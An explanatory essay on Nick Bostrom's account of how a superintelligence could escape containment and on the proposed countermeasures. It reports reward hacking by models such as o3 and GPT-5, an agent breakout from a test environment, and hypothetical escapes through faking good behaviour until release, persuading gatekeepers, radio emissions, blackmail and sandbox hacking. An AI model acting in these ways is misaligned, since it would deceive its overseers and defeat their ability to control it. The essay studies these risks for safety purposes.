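# How a superintelligence could escape containment: Bostrom's routes and the measures against them

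## What containment is and why a superintelligence might resist it

Containment, or boxing, means confining an AI system so that it can affect the world only through restricted, approved channels. People who work on AI safety discuss it mainly as a measure for superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains of interest. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that such a system could have strong reasons to escape its box, and described many ways it might do so or make the box irrelevant.

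The book discusses those ways across several chapters rather than in one list. Chapter 6 mentions hacking and persuasion, two of the six skills Bostrom calls superpowers, in a story about an AI takeover. Chapter 8 covers goals that go wrong and systems that fake good behaviour for their testers. Chapter 9 describes methods of control and how each could fail, and chapter 10 covers whether a machine that only answers questions would be easier to contain. The motive for escaping comes from chapter 7, on what a superintelligence would want.

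### The box and its channels

A confined system is connected to the outside world by two kinds of channel. An information channel carries information into or out of the system, as when engineers load a file of chemistry data before start-up. An action channel, such as a robot arm, lets the system change something outside itself, directly or through people. Many channels are both. Text on a screen informs whoever reads it, and it is also an action channel if the reader orders supplies or changes a line of code because of it.

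Bostrom divides boxing along similar lines, on pages 129 to 131. Physical containment removes the system's means of acting on its surroundings, and informational containment limits what may leave the box. Unplugging the network cable does some of both, but it doesn't remove the gatekeeper, a person who communicates with the confined system and could release it. The programmers are the gatekeepers during development, and the system's owner may be one later. A project could in theory remove gatekeepers and every other channel, but a completely isolated system would be useless. Any useful box lets some information out, even if people only look at the system to learn something.

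Despite its limits, Bostrom thinks quite well of physical confinement. It is easy to set up, works with many designs (including those not built with safety in mind), combines with most other methods, and is unlikely to cause a catastrophe that would not have happened without it. However, it makes the machine less useful and may create some false confidence. Bostrom therefore wants to use it as an extra precaution and rely mainly on other protections.

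In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson, in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to stop an ordinary but untrustworthy program from passing its user's data to anyone else. He pointed out that a program could send signals through side effects not meant for communication, such as its load on the machine. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky tested whether an AI could escape by persuading people. In role-played experiments that began in 2002, he played a boxed AI and talked some human gatekeepers into letting it out. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered a "leakproof" simulated world that would hold an AI and let no information out, and noted that observing such a world already makes it leak. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, in *Thinking Inside the Box*, examined the oracle, a system that acts only by answering questions. They judged that it might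 be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous.

### Where the motive comes from

Containment needs to be strong only if the system inside resists it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued for the two theses that explain why it might, and he repeats them in the book.

The orthogonality thesis holds that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence Bostrom means only skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A machine could be brilliant in this sense and care about nothing except counting the grains of sand on one island. There are exceptions, though, since a very simple system may lack the memory to hold complicated goals, and a mind that could modify itself and urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

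A machine could be superb at planning and still fail to see what is good or act on it, though many people first assume that a sufficiently intelligent being would do both. Bostrom can accept that objective moral facts exist, and even that fully grasping them would move anyone to act, because the machine might lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Such a man may be irrational, but he can still plan perfectly well, and a box has to withstand a machine's ability to plan.

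This reply works, partly because the thesis is so limited. It concerns which minds could exist and leaves open whether any developer would end up with a strange one. To argue that one might, Bostrom adds on page 107 that a simple goal such as calculating digits is easier to code, and easier for an AI to learn, than human flourishing or justice, so a programmer in a hurry would tend to pick it. This argument looks weaker now than it did in 2014, because developers don't code a final goal into a large language model. Training on human writing and human feedback shapes its conduct, and it is hard to say what goal results, if any. That uncertainty is also a concern, though a different one from Bostrom's.

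The second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some subgoals help with almost any final goal, so agents with very different final goals would probably pursue the same ones. Bostrom lists five: self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made the underlying argument in 2008 and called these tendencies "basic drives". Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People feel no urge to file their tax returns, for example, but they do it because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of most other things they want.

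Survival, the goal and resources matter most for containment. An agent that still exists tomorrow can keep working towards its goal. If somebody has replaced the goal in the meantime, the agent will work towards something else, which is a loss by the standard of the goal it has today. And energy, matter and computing power are useful for nearly everything. Bostrom attaches qualifications to all three:

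- Software that can copy itself has little reason to care about any particular machine, so keeping the goal is in a sense more basic than survival.
- An agent may sometimes do best by changing its own goal, for instance to become a partner that others can trust in a deal.
- Gathering resources may not pay for an agent that lacks cheap means of doing it, or that faces rivals of equal strength.

The thesis also predicts only a superintelligence's subgoals, not the steps it would take towards them. Bostrom expects that people often could not guess those steps.

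In 2012 this argument had no real-world example. In August 2026 researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment. They identified it as an empirical demonstration of instrumental convergence. Those agents fell well short of superintelligence, so the pattern seems to require less intelligence than Bostrom mainly had in mind.

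### An AI that only wants digits of pi

Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. If it were confined to one computer with a fixed supply of electricity, it would calculate fewer digits than it could with more processors. It would stop calculating them altogether if its gatekeepers switched it off or, with good intentions, reprogrammed it to do something useful. The AI would therefore have a reason to resist containment even if it didn't hate anyone or value its own life.

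A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how even a small chance of success can favor an escape attempt. Suppose the machine would produce *N* more digits if it stayed where it was, and *k* times as many if it got out and took over more hardware. Suppose also that a failed attempt leads to immediate shutdown, so it produces no more digits. If *p* is the chance of success, an attempt has an expected yield of *p* × *k* × *N*, against *N* for staying put. The attempt has the higher expected yield whenever *p* is greater than 1/*k*. If escaping would multiply the machine's output by a thousand, any chance better than one in a thousand is enough.

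The result depends on the goal having no upper limit. An AI that wanted only the first million digits would gain far less from extra hardware, although Bostrom notes that even a limited goal can leave a reason to gather resources for checking the work repeatedly. The result also depends on cooperation yielding the most digits. Bostrom argues that the AI would stop cooperating at once if it came to expect more digits without people around. If its chance of success is rising, its best plan is to wait, which looks the same as obedience from outside. Bostrom calls the eventual switch the treacherous turn.

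Two early critics, both quoted in *Superintelligence 13*, an online reading-group guide to the start of chapter 9, thought that people would simply step in. The science writer Brian Clegg felt that Bostrom had given too little thought to basic ways of pulling the plug, such as shutting off the power station. The technology writer Kevin Kelly expected engineers to reprogram any AI whose decisions they disliked, and could not see what an AI would gain by making itself unalterable. In the pi example, it would gain protection against people who might change it to calculate something else. Clegg's point is better. Pulling the plug should work if the system sits in one building and its owners have noticed that something is wrong, but most escape routes remove one of those two conditions.

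### What to control, and by when

Bostrom sorts the possible defences into two classes. Capability control limits what a system can do, and has four forms:

- boxing;
- incentives, which arrange the system's surroundings so that cooperation serves its goal;
- stunting, which limits its intellectual faculties or its access to information;
- tripwires, checks that shut it down when they detect signs of danger.

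Motivation selection shapes the system's goals. Designers might write the goal or the rules out directly, or give the system modest goals that keep its effects on the world small, which Bostrom calls domesticity. They might instead give the system a procedure for working out the right values (indirect normativity), or start from a mind with decent motives, such as a human one, and make it more intelligent.

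A better box lowers *p* for the pi machine but does not change its goal. Motivation selection replaces the goal, so that the machine has nothing to gain by leaving. Bostrom would like to use both, so that the system is unable to escape and would not choose to even if it could. Capability control alone mostly delays the danger because, as *Superintelligence 13* observes, constraining one AI does not stop somebody less careful from building an unconstrained one.

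Bostrom says on page 129 that some control method, of either kind, must be in place before the system becomes superintelligent, because nobody could impose one after the system has gained a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate the world. Such a system could stop people from boxing it or rewriting its goal, and instrumental convergence gives it a reason to. A project also can't wait to see how the system behaves, since friendly and unfriendly systems both have reason to behave well while they are in the box. The method therefore has to work the first time, in the first system to become superintelligent.

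How much this deadline matters depends on how likely such a lead is, which is more open to dispute. On page 82, Bostrom gives the example of a project that takes one year to go from a human-level AI to a strong superintelligence. It takes nine months to reach the crossover point, where the AI contributes more to its own improvement than people do, and progress is much faster in the last three. A project with a six-month head start would finish three months before its nearest rival even reached the crossover. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a mostly favourable review of Bostrom's book, raises a doubt from the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson regards intelligence as a name for being good at many mental tasks by means of many good parts. On this view, there is no single place to improve it, and no obvious way for one project to leave the rest of the world behind. If Hanson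 is right, an escaped system would meet others of similar strength and people might recover from a containment failure, although the escape itself would be no harder.

### The routes

Each route needs different channels, which largely determine which measures might stop it. Unlike the other routes, an error in the goal requires no break-out. The system pursues its goal exactly as written, through channels that its owners opened on purpose.

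| Route | Channels it needs | Measures proposed | Pages in *Superintelligence* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal contains an error and the system fulfils it to the letter | Any action channel the owners allow, including people who carry out its plans | Motivation selection, such as domesticity or indirect normativity | 119–125, 138–142, 153 |
| The container has a flaw | An action channel that nobody noticed, such as radio waves from the system's own circuits, or one that a software fault opens | No manipulators, no network connection, a metal mesh against radio signals, tripwires | 94, 129–130, 137 |
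| A gatekeeper gives in to persuasion or trickery | An information channel to a person, who then supplies the action channel | A text-only link, yes/no answers, an oracle design, comparison of several oracles | 130–131, 145–148 |
| The system behaves well until its release | Information channels both ways: signs that a test is under way, and testers who see the good behaviour | Tripwires that search the system's internal processes for deception; motivation selection | 116–119, 128–129, 137 |
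| Capability outruns the designers' foresight | Inward information channels, such as stored data or the system's own code, that reveal more than the designers expected | Stunting, and frequent ability tests that slow or pause the system | 135–138 |

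## Errors in the goal: when the system does what it was told

A company that installs a superintelligence to run its factory has to connect it to the suppliers' ordering systems and to the machines on the floor. If the system's goal contains a mistake, it can do harm through those connections without escaping. A mistaken goal can also turn a modest job into one that never ends and always needs more resources, which gives the system a reason to escape.

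In chapter 8, Bostrom discusses such mistakes as malignant failures, meaning failures that end in extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Most AI projects that fail do so harmlessly, because they run out of money or never produce a very capable system. A malignant failure leaves no chance to try again. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 12* points out that it also requires a lot of success first, since only an extremely competent system could do that much damage. In a weak system, the same mistake would be a bug that somebody would fix.

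### From smiles to electrodes

Perverse instantiation is Bostrom's term for satisfying the letter of a goal in a way that violates what its designers intended. On pages 120 to 122 he goes through a series of goals and finds an unwelcome way to achieve each one:

| Final goal | Perverse way to achieve it |
|---|---|
| Make us smile | Paralyse people's faces into a permanent beaming smile |
| Make us smile without directly interfering with our facial muscles | Stimulate the part of the brain that controls those muscles |
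| Make us happy | Implant electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres |
| Avoid the pangs of a bad conscience | Remove the part of the AI's own mind that produces guilt |
| Collect as much reward as possible over time | Take over the reward mechanism and set the signal to its maximum |

The second goal bans the method the AI used to meet the first, so the AI uses another. The third names happiness itself, which people care about, instead of an outward sign of it. Bostrom generously assumes that the programmers have found a way to define happiness in code. The goal still goes wrong, and electrodes may not be the worst result. A more efficient AI might copy human minds onto computers, record one minute of drugged ecstasy and replay it forever on fast machines, provided that the copies counted as "us". A goal of making the project's sponsor happy could also lead to electrodes.

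The definition might also be wrong. On page 140 Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with pleasure using as few resources as possible. It leaves memory, perception and language out of its simulated minds because its definition of pleasure doesn't require them. If the definition is slightly wrong, the AI may also leave out something that pleasure does require, and fill the universe with computers on which nobody feels anything.

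These outcomes seem absurd partly because people never consider them. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher attributes this to natural human biases and filters. Someone who hears "make people smile" thinks of jokes. An AI without the same filters would compare methods only by how well they produce smiles, and jokes don't always work.

Writing more careful rules may not help much. Bostrom's example is Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. If that means making harm as unlikely as possible, the robot will never act on its other laws, because some action will always reduce the chance of harm by a tiny amount. It is also unclear whether stopping a sadist from tormenting someone harms the sadist. Human laws contain similar gaps, but judges and juries usually ignore readings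 that the lawmakers plainly didn't intend. Legislators can also amend a law that works badly, but a superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage would not have to accept amendments.

Bostrom's examples show that these goals are bad. He goes further on page 122 and says that even if people search as hard as they can for a perverse reading of a goal and find none, they should still worry that a superintelligence will find one. This warning is sensible for a project with only one attempt, but it doesn't establish how likely the disaster is, and no amount of checking could count as evidence against it.

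### Knowing what people meant

Bostrom acknowledges that a superintelligence may well know that nobody wanted to become a drugged recording. But its final goal is still to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant, so it would care about their intentions only where that was useful. For example, it might study those intentions so that it could pretend to share them until nobody could switch it off. Similarly, a tax lawyer can use knowledge of a law's purpose to find a loophole in it.

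Bostrom is right that understanding a wish is different from caring about it. However, if programmers can give a machine the goal of making people happy, it is fair to ask why they couldn't give it the goal of doing what they meant. Bostrom takes this idea seriously. It is close to indirect normativity, one version of which would give the AI the goal of achieving whatever people would have wished for if they had thought about it long and hard. So the dispute is mainly about whether developers can make a system care about their intentions, and making the system more intelligent doesn't settle that.

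The developers of today's language models try to train them to be helpful as people understand the word, but the training can reward only what a human rater or an automatic test detects. In programming tasks, for example, a model can write a program that passes its tests without doing what the user wanted. This is called reward hacking, and it resembles, on a smaller scale, the problem with the last goal in Bostrom's table.

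In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, METR (2025) gave OpenAI's model o3 programming and AI research tasks with automatic scoring, then searched the records for runs in which the model had raised its score by exploiting a flaw in the task or the scoring. METR found this in about 30% of runs on one set of AI research tasks, but in under 1% on a larger and more general set. On one task, which asked for a faster version of a training program, o3 cheated in every run. METR also asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour fitted the user's intentions, and it answered no each time.

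*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests in existing programming tasks so that the tests contradicted the written instructions. A model that followed the instructions would fail the tests, so every pass counted as cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of these tasks, built from real software problems.

Both results support Bostrom's distinction between knowing and caring, at a level far below superintelligence. They fit his picture of a single-minded maximiser less well. If o3 had cared only about its score, it would presumably have looked for flaws in every task, and its cheating rate would not have varied so much between sets of tasks. A model that describes the user's intentions correctly when asked may also not have had them in mind while it was working. The only damage was some false scores, which the researchers noticed.

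### A million paperclips

Bostrom argues that an AI could remain dangerous after taking over its own reward signal, a failure he calls wireheading. Once it had set its reward to the maximum, it would still have a reason to act in the world, as a drug addict does to secure the next dose. The AI might need almost none of its intelligence to enjoy the signal, and could use the rest to prevent interruptions. It could build backup systems and defences, and then more computers to search for dangers it had overlooked.

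Bostrom uses the term "infrastructure profusion" for cases where an agent turns large parts of the reachable universe into equipment for some goal, and humanity loses its future as a side effect. The best-known example is an AI that manages a factory and whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It can always use more metal and energy, so it converts the Earth into paperclips, and then more and more of the universe.

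Bostrom first considers a more modest goal, making at least one million paperclips. The AI would still have a reason to continue after making a million, because it can't be completely certain that it has succeeded. A sensor may be faulty, or some of the paperclips may not meet the specification. On Bostrom's account, a reasonable agent never gives such possibilities a probability of exactly zero. Making more paperclips lowers the probability of failure a little further, and the AI gives up nothing it cares about by doing so.

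Suppose the outcome is worth 1 if the AI has achieved its goal and 0 if it hasn't, and *ε* is the probability that it has failed despite all appearances. Stopping has an expected value of 1 − *ε*. If further work would reduce the probability of failure to *ε*′, continuing has a higher expected value, 1 − *ε*′. If *ε* is one in a billion and making another thousand paperclips would halve it, continuing raises the expected value by half a billionth. The AI continues because nothing in this goal counts against making more paperclips.

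Asking for exactly one million paperclips stops the overproduction, since one more would now spoil the result. But the AI can still reduce *ε*, as it did before by making extra paperclips. It can repeatedly count the paperclips and inspect each one for defects. It can also build computers to think about how it might be wrong, including the possibility that it hallucinated the whole production run. Accepting any number from 999,000 to 1,001,000 makes *ε* smaller at the start, because a miscount of three no longer matters. But *ε* is still above zero, so the AI still has a reason to keep checking.

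Bostrom's last version keeps the goal at one million but changes how the AI chooses its plans. The AI considers possible plans and accepts the first that it expects to succeed with a probability of at least 95%. It then has no reason to raise that probability further, so the argument about *ε* no longer applies. But many plans pass the threshold, and the rule doesn't favor the modest ones. A plan to build a single factory might pass, but a plan to make success as certain as possible by turning the galaxy into infrastructure would pass too. If the AI thinks of the galaxy plan first, it will carry it out.

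This last argument shows only that the threshold offers no guarantee. Designers could make the AI consider easy plans before demanding ones, in which case it would probably find the single factory first. They would have to define "easy" carefully, though, because "Do whatever makes success most likely" is a very short plan to write down, and an AI that tried the simplest plans first might reach it early. The designers want the plan that disturbs the world least, so they need a way to measure disturbance.

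The argument about *ε* is stronger but applies only to one kind of system. An ordinary program can count to a million and halt, even if its counter is broken, because its stopping rule refers to a number in its memory. The goal of Bostrom's AI refers to the actual paperclips, so the AI would have a reason to repair the counter and then check the repair. Bostrom also says on page 123 that the AI would have a reason to stop if its motivation were of a special kind, or if its goal penalised plans with very wide effects. His examples therefore make a good case against building an unrestricted maximiser, but they don't show that every highly capable system will be one.

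### Software that doesn't want anything

Some people have proposed building powerful AI to work like a spreadsheet, which has no goals of its own and wouldn't try to take over the world however capable it became. A user would describe a goal, and the program would return a plan without trying to get anyone to follow it. Bostrom calls this tool-AI and explains on pages 151 to 153 why he thinks it is less safe than it sounds.

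In traditional programming, a programmer has to understand a task well enough to write out the steps. When nobody does, programmers can instead specify what counts as success and have the software search for a solution. In 2014 Bostrom considered such software safe because its searches were too weak to find dangerous plans. He thought a search with something like general intelligence could find them, even if its designers still regarded it as a tool.

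The program might find a solution that meets the criterion in a way nobody intended, which is called a perverse instantiation. It wouldn't have to escape or carry out the plan itself. A user who asked for a technology and then built it could bring about the unintended result. Restricting the program to text would not prevent this, because people would be acting on the text.

Bostrom also expects trouble during the search itself. A sophisticated program would plan its own work, deciding what data to gather and how to use its computing time. It might conclude that the best way to find a solution is to first acquire more computers and get rid of anyone who could interrupt it. If it followed this plan, it would be acting as an agent, although nobody had designed it as one.

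An experiment with flour beetles provides a real example of an unintended solution. Biologists bred the beetles for smaller populations, and might have expected them to lay fewer eggs and develop more slowly. The beetles did both, but they also ate one another more often. A process can therefore produce a nasty solution without wanting anything, as selective breeding did here.

Bostrom also worries that a search could seize computers while it is running, which the beetle example doesn't illustrate. To do this, the software must be able to act on its intermediate plans, through a channel that somebody gave it or failed to notice. A program that can only print its final answer is much less dangerous in this respect. Physical confinement would therefore help against a search that starts to act, but not against a bad plan that a user carries out voluntarily.

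Bostrom doubts that people would settle for tools. The economy contains too many different tasks for anyone to write special software for each, and software that learns new tasks by itself would be far more useful. If agents are likely to appear anyway, he would rather have designers build them on purpose, with the system's values clearly separated from its beliefs so that engineers know where to look for its final goal. Developers have since built agents on purpose from language models, but those models don't have that separation.

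### Harm to minds inside the machine

Bostrom also describes a failure he calls mind crime, which could happen even if the system never escaped and had no means of acting on the outside world. A superintelligence that wanted to understand human psychology might simulate people in so much detail that the simulations were conscious. It could create trillions of them, study how they reacted to different situations, and destroy them when it had learned enough, much as scientists kill laboratory rats at the end of an experiment. Bostrom compares this to genocide, possibly with far more victims than any in history. He doesn't think creating conscious simulations is always wrong, since much would depend on what their lives were like.

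The example assumes that a simulation can be conscious, which philosophers dispute. If it can, boxing doesn't protect the simulated people, and a box that lets out very little information could make the harm harder to discover. Limiting the machine's computing power would protect them more, because simulating trillions of people takes a lot of hardware. Mind crime could also become a way out of the box. Bostrom mentions that an AI might blackmail people outside by threatening to mistreat its simulations, and it would need only an information channel to do this.

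### A goal of having little effect

Telling a superintelligence how to behave in the world at large would mean settling every possible trade-off in advance. It might be feasible, though, to describe good behaviour in one narrow situation with few permitted kinds of action, an approach Bostrom calls domesticity. An oracle, for instance, could have the goal of answering correctly while otherwise affecting the world as little as possible. Answering correctly would be unsafe as its only goal, because the oracle might take over more hardware to improve its accuracy or arrange for people to ask it easier questions.

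A penalty for side effects would, in theory, stop the endless paperclip checks. Suppose that each further round of work carries a penalty *c* for its effects on the world. The AI then continues only while another round would reduce *ε* by more than *c*. If another round of counting would reduce *ε* by half a billionth and carry a penalty of a millionth, the AI stops. Even a tiny penalty can work, because the reductions in *ε* become tiny too.

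But *c* has to measure the right thing. If the AI measured its impact by how much matter it moved, running a large fan would count for more than sending a message that started a war. If it counted only the changes that people noticed, it would have a reason to hide the others. The designers must also choose a baseline to compare the world with. If they choose the world as it was yesterday, the AI might try to prevent changes it did not cause, such as a patient's recovery. If they choose the world as it would have been without the AI, a cure that people asked it to find would count as a huge side effect.

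Bostrom recognises the last difficulty and suggests exempting the consequences of giving accurate and non-manipulative answers. That helps, but somebody then has to define "non-manipulative". He also warns that a superintelligence might revise the concepts its designers used to define the limit. Chemists once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, which they later found didn't exist. If an AI made a similar discovery about the concepts behind "impact" or "designated resources", it is unclear what the limit would still forbid.

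Even so, domesticity looks like the most promising remedy for a system meant to stay in a box. It removes the system's reason to expand, which the box alone does not, and it requires a much simpler goal than human happiness. But the calculation with *c* depends on someone being able to write the penalty into the system's goal. Developers of language models would have to train for small impact instead, and would again rely on a test that might fail to capture what they meant.

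### The Riemann hypothesis after November 2026

Bostrom's other example of infrastructure profusion is an AI whose final goal is to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The AI turns the solar system into computing hardware, including the atoms in the bodies of anyone who cared about the answer. LessWrong's wiki entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says the idea possibly goes back to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in slightly different words.

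On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check mathematical arguments. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

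The absence of a catastrophe doesn't refute Bostrom, because his example concerns an AI that nobody has built, one with a single final goal and so much power that nobody can stop it. Claude worked for a mathematician who could have ended the project, on hardware that Anthropic could have switched off. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account, in which he combined two ideas in a simplified setting and found the right place to apply them, and Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) also credits patient prompting of an unreleased model.

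The proof of the Riemann hypothesis changes how one should read the example. It didn't take the astronomical amount of computing that was easy to imagine in 2014, or a system with that as its only goal. This is good reason to think that an AI able to prove the hypothesis need not be a ruthless maximiser.

Bostrom's point about checking is unaffected. Williams observes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs. People found that reassuring enough to stop checking. An AI whose only goal was the right answer would give those bugs a probability above zero, just as the paperclip AI does with a miscount, so it would have a reason to write another checker and look for more hardware to run it on.

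Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a more alarming conclusion from the proof. He called the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", and compared the news to a company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, short of weapons grade. He expects the same methods to make AI very good at any task with a definite test, including improving AI. Williams thinks this may be right, but that the skill may also not extend far beyond fields such as mathematics and programming. Their disagreement is about how soon a superintelligence might exist, and doesn't settle what goal it would have.

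Snider (2026) argues in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* that AI became superhuman at research before it could act broadly in the world, and that this order is lucky for safety. Claude kept working on the problem. It could have declared the problem too hard or talked Alpöge into an easier one, and Snider doubts that Alpöge would have noticed if it had. Snider concludes from this that people might be able to use such models for safety research. One commenter asked how research on this scale differs from acting in the world. Another, writing as Random Developer, suspected that no lasting form of alignment exists for the models to find.

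Claude's persistence is some evidence that training can produce a very capable system that does what its user meant, at least in mathematics, where a computer can check the result. But this is only one project, and people heard about it because it succeeded. Even if Snider is right about Claude's goals, Anthropic was not relying on them alone. Snider expects that security measures added after an earlier incident would have taken effect if Claude had tried to hack into Harvard's mathematics department for somebody else's solution.

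## Flaws in the container: overlooked physical channels and software faults

Developers who can't be sure of a system's goal have to rely more on its container. In physical containment, the most literal kind, the project shuts the hardware in a closed space with no network connection (Bostrom, pp. 129–130). Bostrom would also remove any robot arms from the box, because the system might use them to build a device that breaks through the wall.

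Most of the advantages Bostrom lists for a locked room come from its crudeness. For instance, the people who build the room don't need to understand how the system inside it thinks.

### Radio waves from a machine without arms

Even a machine with no manipulators moves electrons through its circuits when it computes, and the changing currents give off electromagnetic waves. Bostrom points out that a system might therefore run operations in a pattern that turns its wiring into a crude transmitter and affects nearby radio receivers. He proposes surrounding the machine with a Faraday cage, a metal mesh that blocks radio signals. In the IEET essay, Danaher asks how many readers had thought of radio waves before somebody pointed them out.

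Radio emissions alone would give the system little ability to act on the outside world. To do more than cause interference, it would need a device within range that obeys radio commands, and it would have to work out the right commands without receiving any reply. Bostrom uses the example mainly to show how easily a designer can overlook a channel.

### How far a surprise should lower confidence

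Bostrom concludes from the radio example that whenever people discover a subtle flaw in a plan they had judged safe, they should trust their judgement of the next plan less, even if the flaw was easy to fix.

How much less depends on what they expected to find. Suppose a team doesn't know how good it is at building boxes. Its designs contain either one hidden flaw on average or five, and it considers the two possibilities equally likely. A review catches each flaw with a probability of one half, and the team repairs whatever the review catches. If the number of flaws follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for independent accidents, these invented numbers give the following results:

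| Flaws found and repaired | Probability that the team averages five flaws | Flaws still expected in the design |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0.7 |
| 1 | 40% | 1.3 |
| 2 | 77% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 94% | 2.4 |

Before the review, the team expected to miss 1.5 flaws. If the review finds three, the team should trust the repaired design less than it trusted the original. If it finds only one, the team should be slightly reassured, because a careless team would probably have had more. If the team had already known its average number of flaws per design, the number it found and repaired would not have changed its estimate of how many it missed.

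So Bostrom's inference is right for people who are unsure of their own competence, which surely includes anyone trying to contain a superintelligence. The radio flaw is also harder to catch than an ordinary one, because a reviewer who checks only for arms and cables will miss it. A one-half chance of catching a flaw is therefore too high an estimate for kinds of flaw nobody has thought of.

By the same reasoning, people should become more confident when a thorough search finds nothing. Such a search is more promising for boxes than for goals, because physics allows only a limited number of ways for a signal to leave a room. Engineers can list sound, heat, light, vibration, radio and the power cable, and test for each. They would find it harder to list everything outside the room that might respond to a signal.

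### Two circuits that nobody designed

Bostrom's evidence that hardware contains unexpected channels comes from experiments with evolutionary algorithms, which he describes in Box 9 (page 154). Such an algorithm starts with random designs, scores each one, and makes small random changes to the best to produce the next generation.

Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, wanted a circuit that could distinguish an electrical signal alternating 1,000 times a second from one alternating 10,000 times, by outputting five volts for one and zero for the other. A clock would make this easy, but Thompson allowed no clock and no components outside the reconfigurable chip. The evolutionary algorithm could use only 100 cells in one corner of the chip. Each cell reacted within a few nanoseconds, roughly a hundred thousand times faster than the signals it had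 to time. Many people thought the task was impossible.

The algorithm began with 50 random settings of the 1,800 bits that configure those cells. A computer loaded each setting onto the real chip, played it ten half-second bursts of signal and scored the difference in output voltage. The best of the first 50 circuits produced a constant five volts. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit switched cleanly between the two voltages. The full run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

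Thompson then held cells at constant values to see which ones mattered, and only 32 did. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when he held them constant. He suggested that they might be affecting their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

This surprised engineers because they design such chips on the assumption that a cell is either on or off and affects only the cells it is wired to. Thompson explains that people need these simplifications because nobody could track every physical interaction in the silicon while designing a circuit. The algorithm didn't need them because it scored each circuit only by its output. Assuming that a machine without arms can't affect the room is a similar simplification.

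*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal, from ten transistors and no capacitors. Half of the 20 runs succeeded. But some circuits earned high scores without oscillating steadily, because they were picking up radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory and amplifying them.

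The scoring rule had made this possible. Random transistor circuits almost never oscillate, so to get the process started, the rule also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was only noise. Each test sampled the output for just two milliseconds, and the radio signal the circuits picked up was steady enough over that time to score well. Their aerial was the printed metal tracks on the board they were plugged into. According to Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002), the researchers identified the aerial only after exhaustive testing, and Bird guessed that one sudden mutation had made reception possible.

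Other circuits also depended on their surroundings. Some stopped oscillating when a nearby soldering iron stopped drawing mains power. When the researchers simulated one of the successful oscillators, including all the stray electrical effects they expected, the simulation didn't work. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation can't produce a truly new sensor, because its programmers include only the influences they consider relevant. A project that tested its box only in simulation would likewise miss any physical channel its programmers hadn't thought to include.

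*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained (2021)* describes boxing as limiting a system's sensors and actuators. The evolved radio shows why this is difficult, because a project can limit only the sensors it knows about. It is weaker evidence for Bostrom's transmitter, because the circuit only received radio waves. The ordinary computers in the room are better evidence for that, since they gave off a signal that a few transistors could pick up, although nobody had built them to transmit.

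The algorithm also had feedback that a boxed system would lack. Thompson's run involved about 250,000 tests on the real chip, and each returned a score. A system trying to send a signal out of a sealed room couldn't tell whether an attempt had worked unless something came back in. It would have to work out the method from its knowledge of physics. A superintelligence might manage that, but the experiments don't show that it could.

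The results were fragile too. Thompson's circuit worked perfectly over the ten-degree temperature range in which it had evolved, but faltered when he put a light bulb next to the chip or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. Its score fell by about 7% when he moved it to another part of the same chip. Such fragility would be a serious defect in a product, but it is less reassuring for containment because an escape route may only have to work once.

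### Looking at a sealed machine

Bostrom also mentions circuits that could sense whether an oscilloscope, an instrument that displays electrical signals, was monitoring them. Bird and Layzell describe an electrical effect that required no awareness of being watched. A small current flowed through the oscilloscope to earth, and circuits that had evolved with this connection stopped working when somebody unplugged the instrument. The researchers had connected the oscilloscope to observe the circuits, but it had become part of them.

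Information also flows from the machine to the observer, and Bostrom discusses this direction on page 131. Suppose a project seals a system completely and allows itself only a glance at a status light. The project benefits from running the machine only if what the observer sees could change what somebody does, and in that case the machine's state influences events outside through the observer.

The argument proves that every useful box has a channel, but not that a system could escape through it. The danger depends on how much information the channel carries and how people respond to it. A light that is either on or off conveys one bit each time somebody looks, and the observers decide in advance how to respond. Engineers who open up a machine that has stopped working, or has pretended to, learn far more and have many more ways to react.

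### Faults in the software

Most containers for today's AI systems are sandboxes, which are isolated environments where other programs restrict what the AI can do. Bostrom briefly mentions, in his table of superpowers on page 94, that a boxed AI skilled at hacking could escape through security holes.

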